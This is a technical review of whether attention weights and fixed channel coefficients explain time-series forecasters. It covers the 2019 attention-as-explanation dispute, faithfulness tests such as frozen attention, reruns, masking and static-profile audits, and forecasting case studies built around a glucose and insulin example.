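A coefficient can be the same in every training run and still be wrong. Suppose again that the wearer always takes one unit of insulin per 20 g of carbohydrate, and that training penalises large squared coefficients, as is common. With the scoring rule fixed, every run would produce coefficients of about +0.05 for insulin and 1.00 for carbohydrate. The filter would detect no variation, even if the true coefficients were −20 and 2.

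The filter also makes sense only for numbers that the symmetries do not change. DCIts's coefficients multiply the readings directly, so they can be compared across runs. RETAIN's output weights could average close to zero over several runs that make identical predictions, because their signs differ between runs.

For language models, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) proposes comparing two models that differ only in their seed. For each text, it measures the distance between the two models' attention weights and the distance between their explanations, then checks whether these distances rise and fall together.

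### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace started a long dispute with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which they looked for alternative attention patterns in trained language models. The models classified texts, answered questions or predicted whether one sentence followed from another. In most of them, a recurrent network processed the text in both directions before attention averaged its outputs.

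Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times, without changing the rest of the model, and recorded the median change in the output. For a negative film review with a predicted probability of 0.01 of being positive, the median change was only 0.006. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the original that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In the same review, the model had attended mainly to the word "waste", but they found weights concentrated on "was" that gave the same prediction.

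The difference between two attention patterns ranges from zero, for identical weights, to about 0.69, for weights with no overlap. Many texts had alternative patterns that were close to the maximum difference from the original but barely changed the prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words identify the patients who have it, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

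Jain and Wallace also ranked words by attention and by gradients calculated with attention frozen, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where one means they are identical. Depending on the dataset and class, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent models and from 0.48 to 0.84 for simpler models that process each word separately before averaging. The basic forecaster, GATSM and RETAIN resemble the simpler models because each value depends only on the readings at its own time step, so the paper's most negative results apply to them less directly.

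Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so no single model had to produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

They first checked whether attention was needed at all by training models with equal attention weights. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they dropped those. For the other four, they trained a second model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention weights as far as possible from the original's. The table gives each model's F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

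| Dataset | Original model | Equal attention | Trained alternative | Distance between the alternative's attention and the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

Models trained only to match the original's predictions ended up with attention at distances of 0.04 to 0.10 from the original's. The alternatives in the table are far outside that range but about as accurate as the original. This supports Jain and Wallace's main point, although the trained alternatives were less extreme than the ones found separately for each text.

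Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original model with eight different seeds. The attention weights for single sentences from film reviews changed little, but those for patients without diabetes varied widely. Finding very different attention weights for such a patient is therefore weak evidence against the original ones, since simply retraining with another seed might produce them.

Their best evidence for attention comes from giving the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On full-length film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.700 with weights from a trained alternative. The original weights therefore contained information about the words that the alternative lacked. However, the alternatives in this test differed more from the original than those in the table, so the result may not hold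 for alternatives closer to the original.

### How later work changed the question

Later researchers looked for conditions under which attention is informative. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) trained each combination of network and scoring rule ten times. With one common scoring rule, internal states that contained more information about the output tended to receive higher attention. Ranking the states by attention was unreliable when the weights were close together. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) reviews the dispute and concludes that results vary too much between tasks to guarantee anything about a new one.

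*SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) applies the equal-attention check to time series, using two models that classify brain signals, three datasets and ten seeds. Over 720 matched pairs of runs, fixing the attention weights at equal values changed average performance by at most 0.36 points, and the learned weights were already almost equal. In a forecaster with similarly even attention weights, every effective coefficient would be close to w_c / T, so the fixed coefficients would describe all windows about equally well.

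Removing GATSM's attention module and position information lowered the share of variance explained on air quality from 0.583 to 0.299, so the attention clearly matters there. But for deaths in intensive care, removing them barely changed the score, from 0.853 to 0.854. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, a plot of attention for those patients would explain very little.

Recent papers still disagree about whether attention explains a model. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) reports a consensus that attention is at least one explanation, if not the only one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and intervenes directly, moving 16–24% of the attention in language models and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted. *Interpreting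 Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws a narrower lesson from 2019, which seems the safest, that observing an attention pattern does not prove that the pattern was necessary for the prediction.

### From attention weights to coefficients

None of these experiments tested channel coefficients, and the results apply to them only in part. Jain and Wallace's searches change the attention weights for one text and keep the rest of the model fixed. In a forecaster, the same search could not change w_c. It could change the size of an effective coefficient, but it could reverse the sign only in a model with several heads.

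Wiegreffe and Pinter's approach is more relevant because a retrained model can have different coefficients. A developer could train a second model to match the first one's forecasts while pushing the insulin coefficient towards zero or above. If the second model is just as accurate, the data do not determine the coefficient's sign, even if that sign is stable across ordinary training runs.

One advantage of a coefficient is that the data usually determine it much better than the attention weights of any one window, provided that its channel does not simply rise and fall with the others. Each window has its own attention weights, and the 24 weights of an air-quality window affect a head's output only through nine pooled numbers. The same coefficient, however, must fit all of the roughly 10,000 training windows in that dataset.

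## How to test a coefficient explanation

Even a coefficient that the data determine well can be a poor guide to a forecast, because the model recalculates its attention weights for every input. Anyone who can run the model can test how much this matters. The tests differ in what they change and what they hold fixed, and some provide no evidence about coefficients.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What to measure |
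|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | One reading | Attention weights, all other readings | Change in the forecast |
| Full rerun | One reading | All other readings | Change in the forecast and its sign |
| Masking | Some attention weights, set to zero | Readings and coefficients | Change in the forecast |
| Replacement | All attention weights | Readings and coefficients | Change in the forecast and its error |
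| Synthetic data | The data, which now follow a known rule | The rule | Difference between the explanation and the rule |

### Changing an input with frozen attention

A developer runs the model on a window, stores the attention weights, changes one reading, and recalculates the forecast with the stored weights. The explanation passes if the forecast changes by the effective coefficient times the change in the reading.

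In the basic model, a coefficient explanation always passes a test that reuses the stored attention weights, so a perfect score only confirms the algebra. With those weights fixed, the forecast is a linear function of the readings, and adding δ to one reading changes the forecast by exactly a_t w_c δ. A third unit of insulin lowers the glucose forecast by 11.5 mg/dL, as the effective coefficient predicts. Any scoring rule that produced the same attention weights in the original run would give the same result.

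A failed test is more useful than a passed one because it points to a programming error or to a calculation that the display leaves out. PatchDecomp's rescaling of each series is one such calculation, and it changes with the readings even when attention is frozen.

The test is also less trivial in deep networks, which have many nonlinear layers between the input and the output. Huang and Chan (2026) use it on language models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, where they call it "fixed routing". They regard it as a local check of how much the words matter in the context of the original input.

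### Running the whole model again

The full rerun makes the same change but lets the model recalculate its attention weights. Huang and Chan call this version "dynamic routing". The table shows the results of both tests on the glucose model, starting from two units of insulin. All changes are in mg/dL.

| Meal | Change in insulin | Frozen attention | Full rerun | Gap | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
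| 40 g | Add a third unit | −11.5 | −9.2 | +2.3 | Yes |
| 40 g | Remove both units | +23.0 | +3.6 | −19.4 | Yes |
| 100 g | Add a third unit | −11.5 | +4.6 | +16.1 | No |
| 100 g | Remove both units | +23.0 | −25.5 | −48.6 | No |

The gap between the two tests measures the attention path. With a prime marking quantities after the change, it equals

gap = Σ_t (a′_t − a_t) v′_t

The formula uses the new values, so the gap includes the joint effect of the changes in attention and values. For the third unit after the small meal, changing attention while keeping the old values would raise the forecast by 4.6, and the joint effect lowers it by 2.3, leaving the gap of +2.3. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead assigns the joint effect to the values, by multiplying their changes by the new attention weights. This makes the value path −13.8 and the attention path +4.6,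 and the total is still −9.2.

The interaction between changed attention and changed values is not always small. *ICL-R* (2026) measures how worked examples in a prompt change the attention outputs of a model that handles images and text. Changed attention made up 29.2% of the total size of the effects, changed values 25.7%, their interaction 20.0% and information taken directly from the examples 25.1%. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) changes only the attention or only the values of selected heads, and warns that the two results do not add up to the complete effect. A developer should therefore run the model with everything recalculated rather than add up the results of partial tests.

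If a model computes attention from query-key scores, a developer can also recalculate attention with only the query or only the keys changed. This separates the two effects that *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) calls query gating and key gating.

The size of the gap does not show whether the coefficient gets the direction right. After the small meal, removing both units produces a gap of −19.4 without reversing the sign, while a smaller gap of +16.1 reverses it after the large meal. A report should therefore include a sign-agreement rate, the share of tested changes for which the coefficient and the full rerun give the same direction. In the table, the rate is two out of four.

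In practice, an explanation can also match the size of effects better than their direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests explanations of 116 internal features of a neural network by strengthening each feature. In the linear version of the test, SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but −0.05 with their direction. The linear model's fixed weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. This suggests that fixed coefficients can contain useful information about direction, although a correlation of 0.41 is far from reliable.

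A sign-agreement rate depends heavily on which changes the developer tests. With linear scores, raising a channel equally at every step changes the forecast by exactly w_c per unit, so a test that used only such changes would miss every reversal in the table. The developer should test changes like the ones users will ask about, such as adding one unit to a single dose. The developer should also report results separately for different circumstances, because a rate of 90% is much less reassuring if all the failures follow large meals, when a wrong prediction about insulin could do the most harm.

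### Masking attention weights

Another test keeps the readings fixed and changes the attention weights. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used it on models that classified reviews and questions. They set the highest attention weight to zero, divided the remaining weights by their sum so that they again added up to one, and recorded the change in the output. Without the division, the weighted average would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. They then repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight.

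Removing the highest attention weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. However, in the models reported in most detail, 84–90% of texts kept the same classification whichever of the two weights was removed. Even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing either often had almost the same effect.

Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights, starting with the highest, until the classification changed. If attention ranked the parts of a text well, this should have taken few removals. Ranking the weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took fewer, and did so on more than half of the texts in ten of the 16 models that process words in context. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

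The basic forecaster shows one reason for the noise. Masking step t and renormalising changes the forecast by

−a_t (v_t − v̄) / (1 − a_t)

Masking a step whose value equals the attention-weighted mean doesn't change the forecast, however much attention the step gets. In the original glucose window, the first and last steps each have an attention weight of 0.21, but masking the first raises the forecast by 8.9 and masking the last raises it by 3.5. Masking the middle step, which has the most attention, lowers the forecast by 23.

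Masking can show which time steps matter, but it doesn't test the channel coefficients. The glucose model with coefficients of −20 for insulin and 2 for carbohydrate gives the middle step a value of 190, and so does the alternative with +20 and 0. The two models also have the same attention weights, so they give identical results whichever step is masked, even though their insulin coefficients have opposite signs. To check the coefficients, a developer has to change the channel values.

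### Replacing attention with a static profile

If the forecasts barely depend on how the attention weights vary between windows, a static profile ā_t can replace the weights, and each reading then has a fixed effective coefficient, ā_t w_c. The direct test is to run the model with this profile, or with the attention weights from another window, and compare the forecasts with the original ones. A heat map of varying attention weights doesn't show whether the variation affects the forecasts.

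Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, developed such a test for language models and call it Frozen-Controller Auditing. A controller is the part of a model that calculates coefficients from the input. The audit has five steps:

1. Run the unmodified model on a separate set of texts and average its coefficients into static profiles.
2. Run the model on each test text and store all the coefficients that the controller calculates.
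3. Switch off the controller and run the model with the stored coefficients. Continue only if the output matches the original exactly.
4. Run it again with coefficients from a different text, with coefficients shuffled among the tokens, or with a static profile.
5. Measure how much worse the predictions become.

Because the coefficients come from the unmodified run, the controller cannot react to the disturbance and add effects of its own.

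Li and colleagues audited two kinds of model. FeatureGate multiplies each layer's output by a coefficient calculated for each token. MUDDPythia uses its coefficients to mix information from earlier layers into later ones. The table gives the increase in prediction error, measured in nats. An increase of one nat divides the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token by about 2.7.

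| Replacement | FeatureGate, 76 million parameters | MUDDPythia, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients from another text | 0.00095 | 1.91 |
| Coefficients shuffled among tokens | 0.0019 | 2.96 |
| Static profile | 0.0013 | 1.98 |
| Static profile that also varies by position | 0.00056 | 1.02 |
| Reference with the learned structure removed | 0.098 | 7.42 |

To summarise a static profile, Li and colleagues calculate

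retention = 1 − (error added by the profile) / (error added by the reference)

For FeatureGate, the profile has one coefficient per layer and the reference has one for the whole model. The profile retained 98.70% of the performance gap, averaged over seven training runs, and 99.43% in a version with 504 million parameters. FeatureGate's coefficients vary with the input, but that variation contributes little to the model's performance. Differences between layers accounted for 87–96% of the variance.

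MUDDPythia depends on getting the right coefficients for each text. Using another text's coefficients added 1.91 nats, which divides the average probability of the correct token by 6.7. This also shows that the audit can detect dependence. The static profile added almost two nats even though its retention was 73.33%, so Li and colleagues insist on reporting the absolute increase beside the percentage. They also advise against comparing retention between the two models, because the references differ. They tested only one trained MUDDPythia model, so other training runs might behave differently.

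Li and colleagues tested only language models, and neither controller produced attention weights over time steps, so applying the audit to forecasters extends their work. The procedure is still easy to apply to forecasters, with the scoring rule and softmax as the controller. In the glucose example where half of the windows contain a dose, the static profile is 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. With this profile, the forecast is 178 instead of 183 after the 40 g meal, and 233 instead of 252 after the 100 g meal. With the equal attention weights of a window without insulin, the forecast after the 40 g meal is 173.

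A forecasting audit should compare forecasts window by window as well as measure the average error, because two sets of attention weights can be equally accurate overall and still give different forecasts for individual windows. If the differences are small in every window, fixed effective coefficients describe the existing forecasts well. They may still give wrong answers to what-if questions, because the audit never lets the attention weights respond to a changed reading. A developer can remove that risk by using the static profile in the finished model. If the differences are large, the model needs its varying attention weights.

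### Synthetic data with known rules

With real data, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Researchers can instead generate series from a known rule, train a model on them and compare the model's explanation with the rule.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 such datasets for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each example in the synthetic series had 50 channels and 50 time steps. The two classes differed only in a known block of readings, where the researchers added a constant for one class and subtracted it for the other. They trained several types of network, including Transformers, and analysed models with more than 95% accuracy. Common explanation methods often found the right time steps but not the right channels. If one reading at a time step received a high score, almost all the others at that step did too.

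This problem could also affect forecasting models that use attention, because each attention weight applies to all channels at a time step. Ismail and colleagues got much better results by scoring time steps first and then scoring the channels within the important ones.

Their results also cast doubt on masking tests. They removed the readings that each method ranked highest and measured the loss of accuracy. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest loss were among the worst at finding the informative readings.

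*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software for generating such data. The software adds a pattern, such as a pulse, to background noise and records its location. Baer warns that a model may learn an unintended shortcut, such as a difference in overall signal level between the classes. An explanation that correctly identified the shortcut would then score poorly.

A model trained on simulated glucose might learn a coefficient of +20 for insulin when the simulation uses −20. An explanation that displays +20 would describe the model correctly but the simulation incorrectly. A developer therefore needs to compare the model with the rule that generated the data, and separately compare the explanation with the model's responses in full reruns.

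The rule that generates the test data should have effects of known direction and size, because a test that only checks where the important readings are cannot detect a wrong sign. It would also help to include a channel that affects only the attention weights. The correct coefficient for this channel is zero, but changing the channel's values can change the forecast a lot. A test that misses this effect would also miss the attention path in real data.

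### Unrealistic inputs and the choice of baseline

Any test that changes readings can create windows unlike any in the training data. If a developer sets a glucose reading to zero, for example, the forecast may change a lot more because the window is unusual than because the reading is important. Ismail and colleagues avoided this by drawing replacements from the distribution that generated the data, which they knew because the data were synthetic. With real data, a developer can take replacement readings from similar windows.

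Huang and Chan describe a gentler test for language models, in which each word is kept with a probability equal to its importance score. They found that the test favoured explanation methods with high average scores, because those methods kept more of the text. They correct for this by making every method keep the same expected share of words. Comparisons between explanations of a forecaster need a similar precaution, since an explanation can look better just because the test disturbed fewer readings.

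The replacement value matters even when it is realistic. In the original glucose window, replacing the current reading of 160 with the window's average of 150 lowers the forecast by 2.1, while replacing it with zero lowers the forecast by 33.9. Glucose does not affect the attention weights in this model, so the whole difference comes from the replacement value.

When channels are correlated, the tester must also choose which ones to hold fixed. Removing the insulin but leaving the 40 g meal simulates a missed injection and raises the forecast by 3.6. Removing both simulates skipping the meal and its usual dose, and lowers the forecast by 23. If the training data contain almost no meals without insulin, the first result still shows how the model behaves, but it deserves little trust as a prediction about the patient.

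### Direct and mediated influence

Readings from the same series are also correlated over time. If an earlier reading affects a later one and the model uses only the later one, the earlier reading has a mediated influence on the forecast but no direct influence. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that many explanation methods confuse these two kinds of influence.

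The argument uses two readings, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is δ times x₁ plus random noise. One model forecasts β x₂ and does not use x₁. A second forecasts β x₂ + γ x₁. Suppose a method scores x₁ by how much knowing it changes the expected forecast. When x₁ is one unit above average, x₂ is also likely to be higher, so the first model's expected forecast changes by βδ. The second model's changes by βδ + γ. With δ = 0.5, β = 2 and γ = −2, the changes are +1 and −1. A method that reports only the size of the change gives x₁ the same importance in both models, although the first never uses it.

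In a second example, there is no noise, so x₂ always equals δ x₁. A third model forecasts β x₂ + γ (x₂ − δ x₁). The term in parentheses is zero for every window that can occur, so the model's forecasts match the first model's. But a test that changes x₁ alone breaks the relationship between x₁ and x₂ and changes the third model's forecast.

The table gives the paper's scores for x₁. By the paper's criterion, a method is correct if its score is zero for the first and third models and positive for the second.

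| Type of method | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT fill in missing readings with realistic values from a learned model. Both avoided false alarms but missed the direct influence in the second model, which Dynamask barely detected.

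The critique overstates its case in places. It argues that SHAP credits x₁ in a model like the first, but in its own experiment KernelSHAP gave x₁ a score of zero there. Whether a nonzero score for x₁ is wrong in the third model depends on the user's question. Such a score misdescribes normal windows, but it is correct as a warning about sensor faults, because the formula multiplies x₁ by −γδ and the forecast would change accordingly if a faulty sensor corrupted only that reading.

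Rerunning the full model with one input changed and all other readings fixed measures only that input's direct influence on the forecast. If a patient took insulin two hours ago, the dose has already lowered the later glucose readings in the window. Changing the recorded dose while keeping those readings shows how the model uses the record. To learn what would have happened with a larger dose, the patient would also need an estimate of how it would have changed the later readings, which the forecaster does not supply.

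### Attribution rules for attention

Fully rerunning a small forecaster for every reading takes little compute. A window with 36 steps and three channels needs only 108 reruns. This takes too much compute in large networks, so researchers use attribution rules that estimate the importance of all inputs from a single run. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common family of these rules, works backwards layer by layer to divide the output among the inputs.

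In the basic forecaster, the constant-attention rule of Ali and colleagues gives exactly the listed contributions. Its good results in their tests come more from holding the scaling factor in the normalisation layers constant than from freezing attention. One test adds words to an empty film review in order of importance, and a higher score is better. A plain gradient method scored 0.920, freezing only attention scored 0.911, freezing only the scaling factor scored 0.935, and freezing both scored 0.939. Across nine datasets, freezing attention alone improved six scores, by at most 0.025.

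Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that constant attention ignores part of the model. Their rule first divides the relevance of each product a_t v_t equally between the attention weight and the value. It then passes the attention weight's share, R(a_t), back through softmax to the score:

R(e_t) = e_t [R(a_t) − a_t Σ_s R(a_s)]

Softmax produces equal weights even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from the input. Achtibat and colleagues therefore accept that some relevance is not assigned to any input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same softmax rule by multiplying gradients by inputs, which shows that the rule depends on the slope at the original scores.

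The glucose model shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The table gives the relevance of two units of insulin, in mg/dL, and the effect from full reruns for comparison.

| Method | After 40 g | After 100 g |
|---|---|---|
| Attention held constant | −23.0 | −23.0 |
| Relevance passed through softmax | −6.6 | +8.0 |
| Forecast with the dose minus forecast without it | −3.6 | +25.5 |

Here the softmax rule, unlike the constant rule, shows the reversal after the large meal. But the sizes it gives are wrong, and after the small meal it leaves 82 of the 173 mg/dL unassigned.

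Experiments on larger models do not consistently favour one rule. Achtibat and colleagues removed words in order of relevance and measured how well each ranking separated important words from unimportant ones. For the language model Llama 2 on film reviews, their rule scored 2.50 and constant attention scored 1.72. For an image classifier, the scores were almost equal, at 6.19 and 6.06, once both methods used the same noise-reduction technique.

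*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules' scores for each word with the effect of removing that word and rerunning the model. On single sentences from film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for constant attention and 0.22 for the softmax rule. On full-length reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The paper suggests that the slope used by the softmax rule may be a poor guide to a change as large as removing a word. The study covered only one language model, BERT, and some simple networks. Even the highest correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained.

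The softmax method splits each product equally between its two factors, so the share each number gets depends on how a programmer groups the multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, calculating (2 × 3) × 4 assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three numbers, while 2 × (3 × 4) assigns 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero would make the product zero in both cases.

A later test on an image classifier, in *Playing the network backward* (2026), also supports treating attention as constant. Using the full gradient through attention instead made all nine faithfulness scores worse, four of them significantly. But earlier rules of this kind assign no relevance to the position of each item, as Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP*. In a forecaster such as GATSM, which uses position to calculate attention, such rules would leave out part of the explanation.

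Two explanations can both score well in removal tests and still disagree. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which studies neural networks that plan vehicle routes, three attribution methods were almost equally good at finding the input whose removal changed a decision, but they emphasised different kinds of information. When a user asks what would happen if an input changed, and the forecaster is small enough to rerun, there is little reason to rely on any of these explanations instead of rerunning it with the changed input.

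## What tests on forecasting models have found

The following studies provide evidence on parts of the question, such as whether attention weights identify influential inputs and whether a large learned number implies a large effect. Most test attention weights, usually in models without fixed channel coefficients, and two compare learned coefficients with a rule the researchers knew in advance. None changes a channel, reruns the forecaster and compares the result with a fixed channel coefficient.

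### Attention and the hour of peak demand

Grid operators need to know when electricity demand will peak as well as how high it will go. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) tested whether attention weights show when a model predicts that peak. The paper's model forecasts Panama's demand for the next 24 hours from the previous 168. It condenses the past week into one vector, which attends to the 24 coming hours. Each of these hours has 12 weather values and three calendar values, but no demand value. The weather values are historical records, so the model in effect receives a perfect weather forecast.

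The hour with the most attention can be hours away from the hour at which the model forecasts the peak. Akamatsu and Yamanaka compared both with the hour of the actual peak on 31 days in January 2019. The hour with the most attention missed the actual peak by a median of five hours and never matched it. The forecast peak hour had a median error of zero and was exactly right on 16 days. It was closer to the actual peak than the hour with the most attention on 27 days and further away on two.

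Choosing the single highest hour can be unreliable when attention is spread out, so the researchers also added up the attention on the three hours centred on the actual peak. These hours received about 14.5% of the attention, compared with 12.5% if all hours had equal weights. The concentration was about the same around the previous week's peak hour.

The attention weights still followed a similar pattern from day to day. Each day's 24 weights had a correlation of 0.83, on average, with the average profile. This does not show that a static profile could replace the weights, because correlation compares the shapes of two profiles but not how strongly each varies. The study does not report forecasts made with the average profile.

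To find out where the pattern came from, Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced all 12 weather values with their training averages and reran the model. The attention became almost equal across the 24 hours, so the weather affects the attention weights, which is the first half of an attention path. The second half, the effect of those weights on the forecast, remains unmeasured because the paper does not report the new forecasts.

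The replacement also gave every hour the same weather, and holidays and school terms rarely change within a day, so the hours became nearly identical. Nearly identical hours get nearly identical scores, and softmax would give them nearly equal weights whatever the model had learned, unless the model also used each hour's position. The result is good evidence that the pattern comes from differences in weather between hours, but weaker evidence that the pattern matters for the forecast.

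The researchers then trained the model three times with different seeds and compared the runs on 30 days.

| Training run | Median error of the forecast's peak | Median error of the attention maximum | Days when the forecast's peak was closer | Days when the attention maximum was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 hours | 4.5 hours | 26 | 2 |
| Second | 0 hours | 6 hours | 25 | 2 |
| Third | 0 hours | 1 hour | 22 | 2 |

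The forecast beat the attention maximum in every run, by a margin that depended heavily on the seed. In the third run, the attention maximum was within an hour of the peak on at least half of the days. Attention may not have followed the peak, though, because demand has a daily rhythm, and a profile that barely changes from day to day can fall close to the usual peak hour by chance.

This study tests only attention, and only one interpretation of it. The model uses the same 24 attention weights for all 24 hourly forecasts, so the weights cannot show what matters for a particular hour's forecast. Akamatsu and Yamanaka point out that weather can affect demand with a delay, so attention to a hot morning may be appropriate even if demand peaks in the afternoon. On the two main measures of peak timing, the model did no better than repeating the previous week, so it may get the timing mostly from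 past demand rather than the weather.

The distance between the attention maximum and the forecast's peak also did not help identify forecasts with mistimed peaks. Its rank correlation with the error in the forecast's peak time was only 0.08.

### Masking the most attended inputs

Two other studies used the masking test and reached a more favourable conclusion about attention. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) forecast the next measurements in patients' records, where each variable is measured on its own irregular schedule. Their model distributes attention among variables instead of time steps. On a dataset with 37 variables, they masked the three most attended variables for each prediction, rescaled the remaining weights and measured the change in squared error. They then repeated the test with the three least attended variables.

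Masking the three most attended variables raised the average squared error by 0.0417, from about 0.002, a nearly twentyfold increase. Masking the three least attended variables changed it by about −0.00001. The effect varied widely among the predicted variables, as the table shows for five of them, with errors in thousandths.

| Predicted variable | No masking | Three most attended masked | Three least attended masked |
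|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 1.52 | 199.62 | 1.51 |
| Breathing rate | 1.71 | 60.32 | 1.71 |
| Creatinine | 2.02 | 9.06 | 2.02 |
| Glucose | 6.41 | 10.47 | 6.41 |
| Troponin I | 63.79 | 75.94 | 64.02 |

Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the attention weights are faithful. The model clearly relies on the variables that receive the most attention, but the comparison with the least attended ones is an easy test. In one example, a creatinine forecast, the eight most attended variables receive 97% of the attention. The three least attended variables must have weights close to zero, so removing them could hardly change the forecast even if attention ranked the other variables badly. A comparison with three randomly chosen variables would have been more informative.

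In another of their examples, a patient's last lactate reading was 16.96 mmol/L, and the model forecast 21.33. Bicarbonate had the highest attention weight, at 0.22, followed by lactate at 0.17. But the model starts from the last reading and uses attention only to calculate corrections, which were +4.13 and +0.24 here. About 80% of the forecast therefore came directly from the last lactate reading, and the attention weights don't reflect that contribution.

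CVTA calculates attention scores from each variable's identity, whether it has been measured, and the time since its last measurement, but not from the measured values. If a lactate reading changes but its time stays the same, the attention weights don't change, so frozen and recomputed attention give identical forecasts. This design is unusual, which limits what CVTA's results, including the masking results, can show about other forecasters.

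Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026), in *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*, include the random comparison. Their model forecasts influenza-like illness in the United States 12 weeks ahead from 36 weeks of surveillance figures and accompanying text, and applies attention in both directions between the figures and the text. For each direction, they masked three of the 36 weeks and recorded the increase in squared error.

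| Weeks masked | Figures-to-text attention | Text-to-figures attention |
|---|---|---|
| Three most attended | 0.035 | 1.444 |
| Three at random | 0.020 | 0.167 |
| Three least attended | 0.017 | 0.003 |

In both directions, masking the most attended weeks increased the error most. The ranking of most attended, random and least attended weeks stayed the same when the researchers masked anything from one to 12 weeks. For text-to-figures attention, the increase of 1.44 is larger than the model's usual error, which averaged 1.12 over ten training runs. For figures-to-text attention, masking the most attended weeks increased the error less than twice as much as masking random weeks, and masking random weeks increased it hardly more than masking the least attended.

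Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the large effect may have a simpler explanation, recency. The weeks with the most text-to-figures attention were overwhelmingly the most recent ones, and recent weeks help almost any forecaster. Masking the three latest weeks regardless of their attention weights would have shown how much of the 1.44 comes from recency.

It is also unclear what the masking removed. In the paper's equations, the queries in this direction come from the text and the values from the figures, so masking would remove weeks of surveillance figures. The appendix instead attributes the large effect to the loss of text. If the equations are right, the result may mainly confirm the accepted view that recent case figures help forecast influenza.

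Both studies test attention and not coefficients, so neither shows whether a higher reading would raise or lower the forecast.

### What attention adds to accuracy

Whether a static profile could replace a forecaster's attention weights depends partly on how much accuracy the varying weights add. Researchers often test this by removing a component and comparing accuracy with and without it, but the result depends on what they remove.

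In GATSM, adding the attention module and position information together raised the share of variance explained on air quality data from 0.299 to 0.583. This gain does not isolate the effect of input-dependent attention, because the additions also let GATSM weight some time steps more than others, use a different pattern in each head, and take account of each step's position. A static profile for each head would allow all three without adapting the weights to the input window.

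The published scores don't include a version of GATSM that learns one fixed profile per head. If that version explained 0.56 of the variance in air quality, nearly all the gain would come from weighting time steps unequally, and the developer could use fixed effective coefficients with little loss of accuracy. If it explained only 0.35, the varying weights would be essential. The published scores are consistent with either result. The unchanged score for deaths in intensive care is easier to interpret, because if the whole module doesn't improve accuracy, one part of it can't contribute much.

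An ablation of CVTA comes closer to isolating varying attention, although Joshi and Hauskrecht designed it to test the value of timing information. They set the time since every variable's last measurement to zero. In CVTA this information affects only the attention scores, so without it the weights can depend on little more than which variables the record contains. The change in error differed widely between the four hospital datasets:

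| Dataset | Increase in squared error without elapsed times |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 3.9% |
| Physionet | 6.6% |
| MIMIC-IV | 7.0% |
| MIMIC-HiRes | 69.4% |

On three of the datasets, nearly fixed attention weights would reduce accuracy modestly. MIMIC-HiRes records events to the nearest second and has the most missing values of the four, so the age of a measurement plausibly matters much more there. The benefit of varying attention seems to depend on the data as much as on the model.

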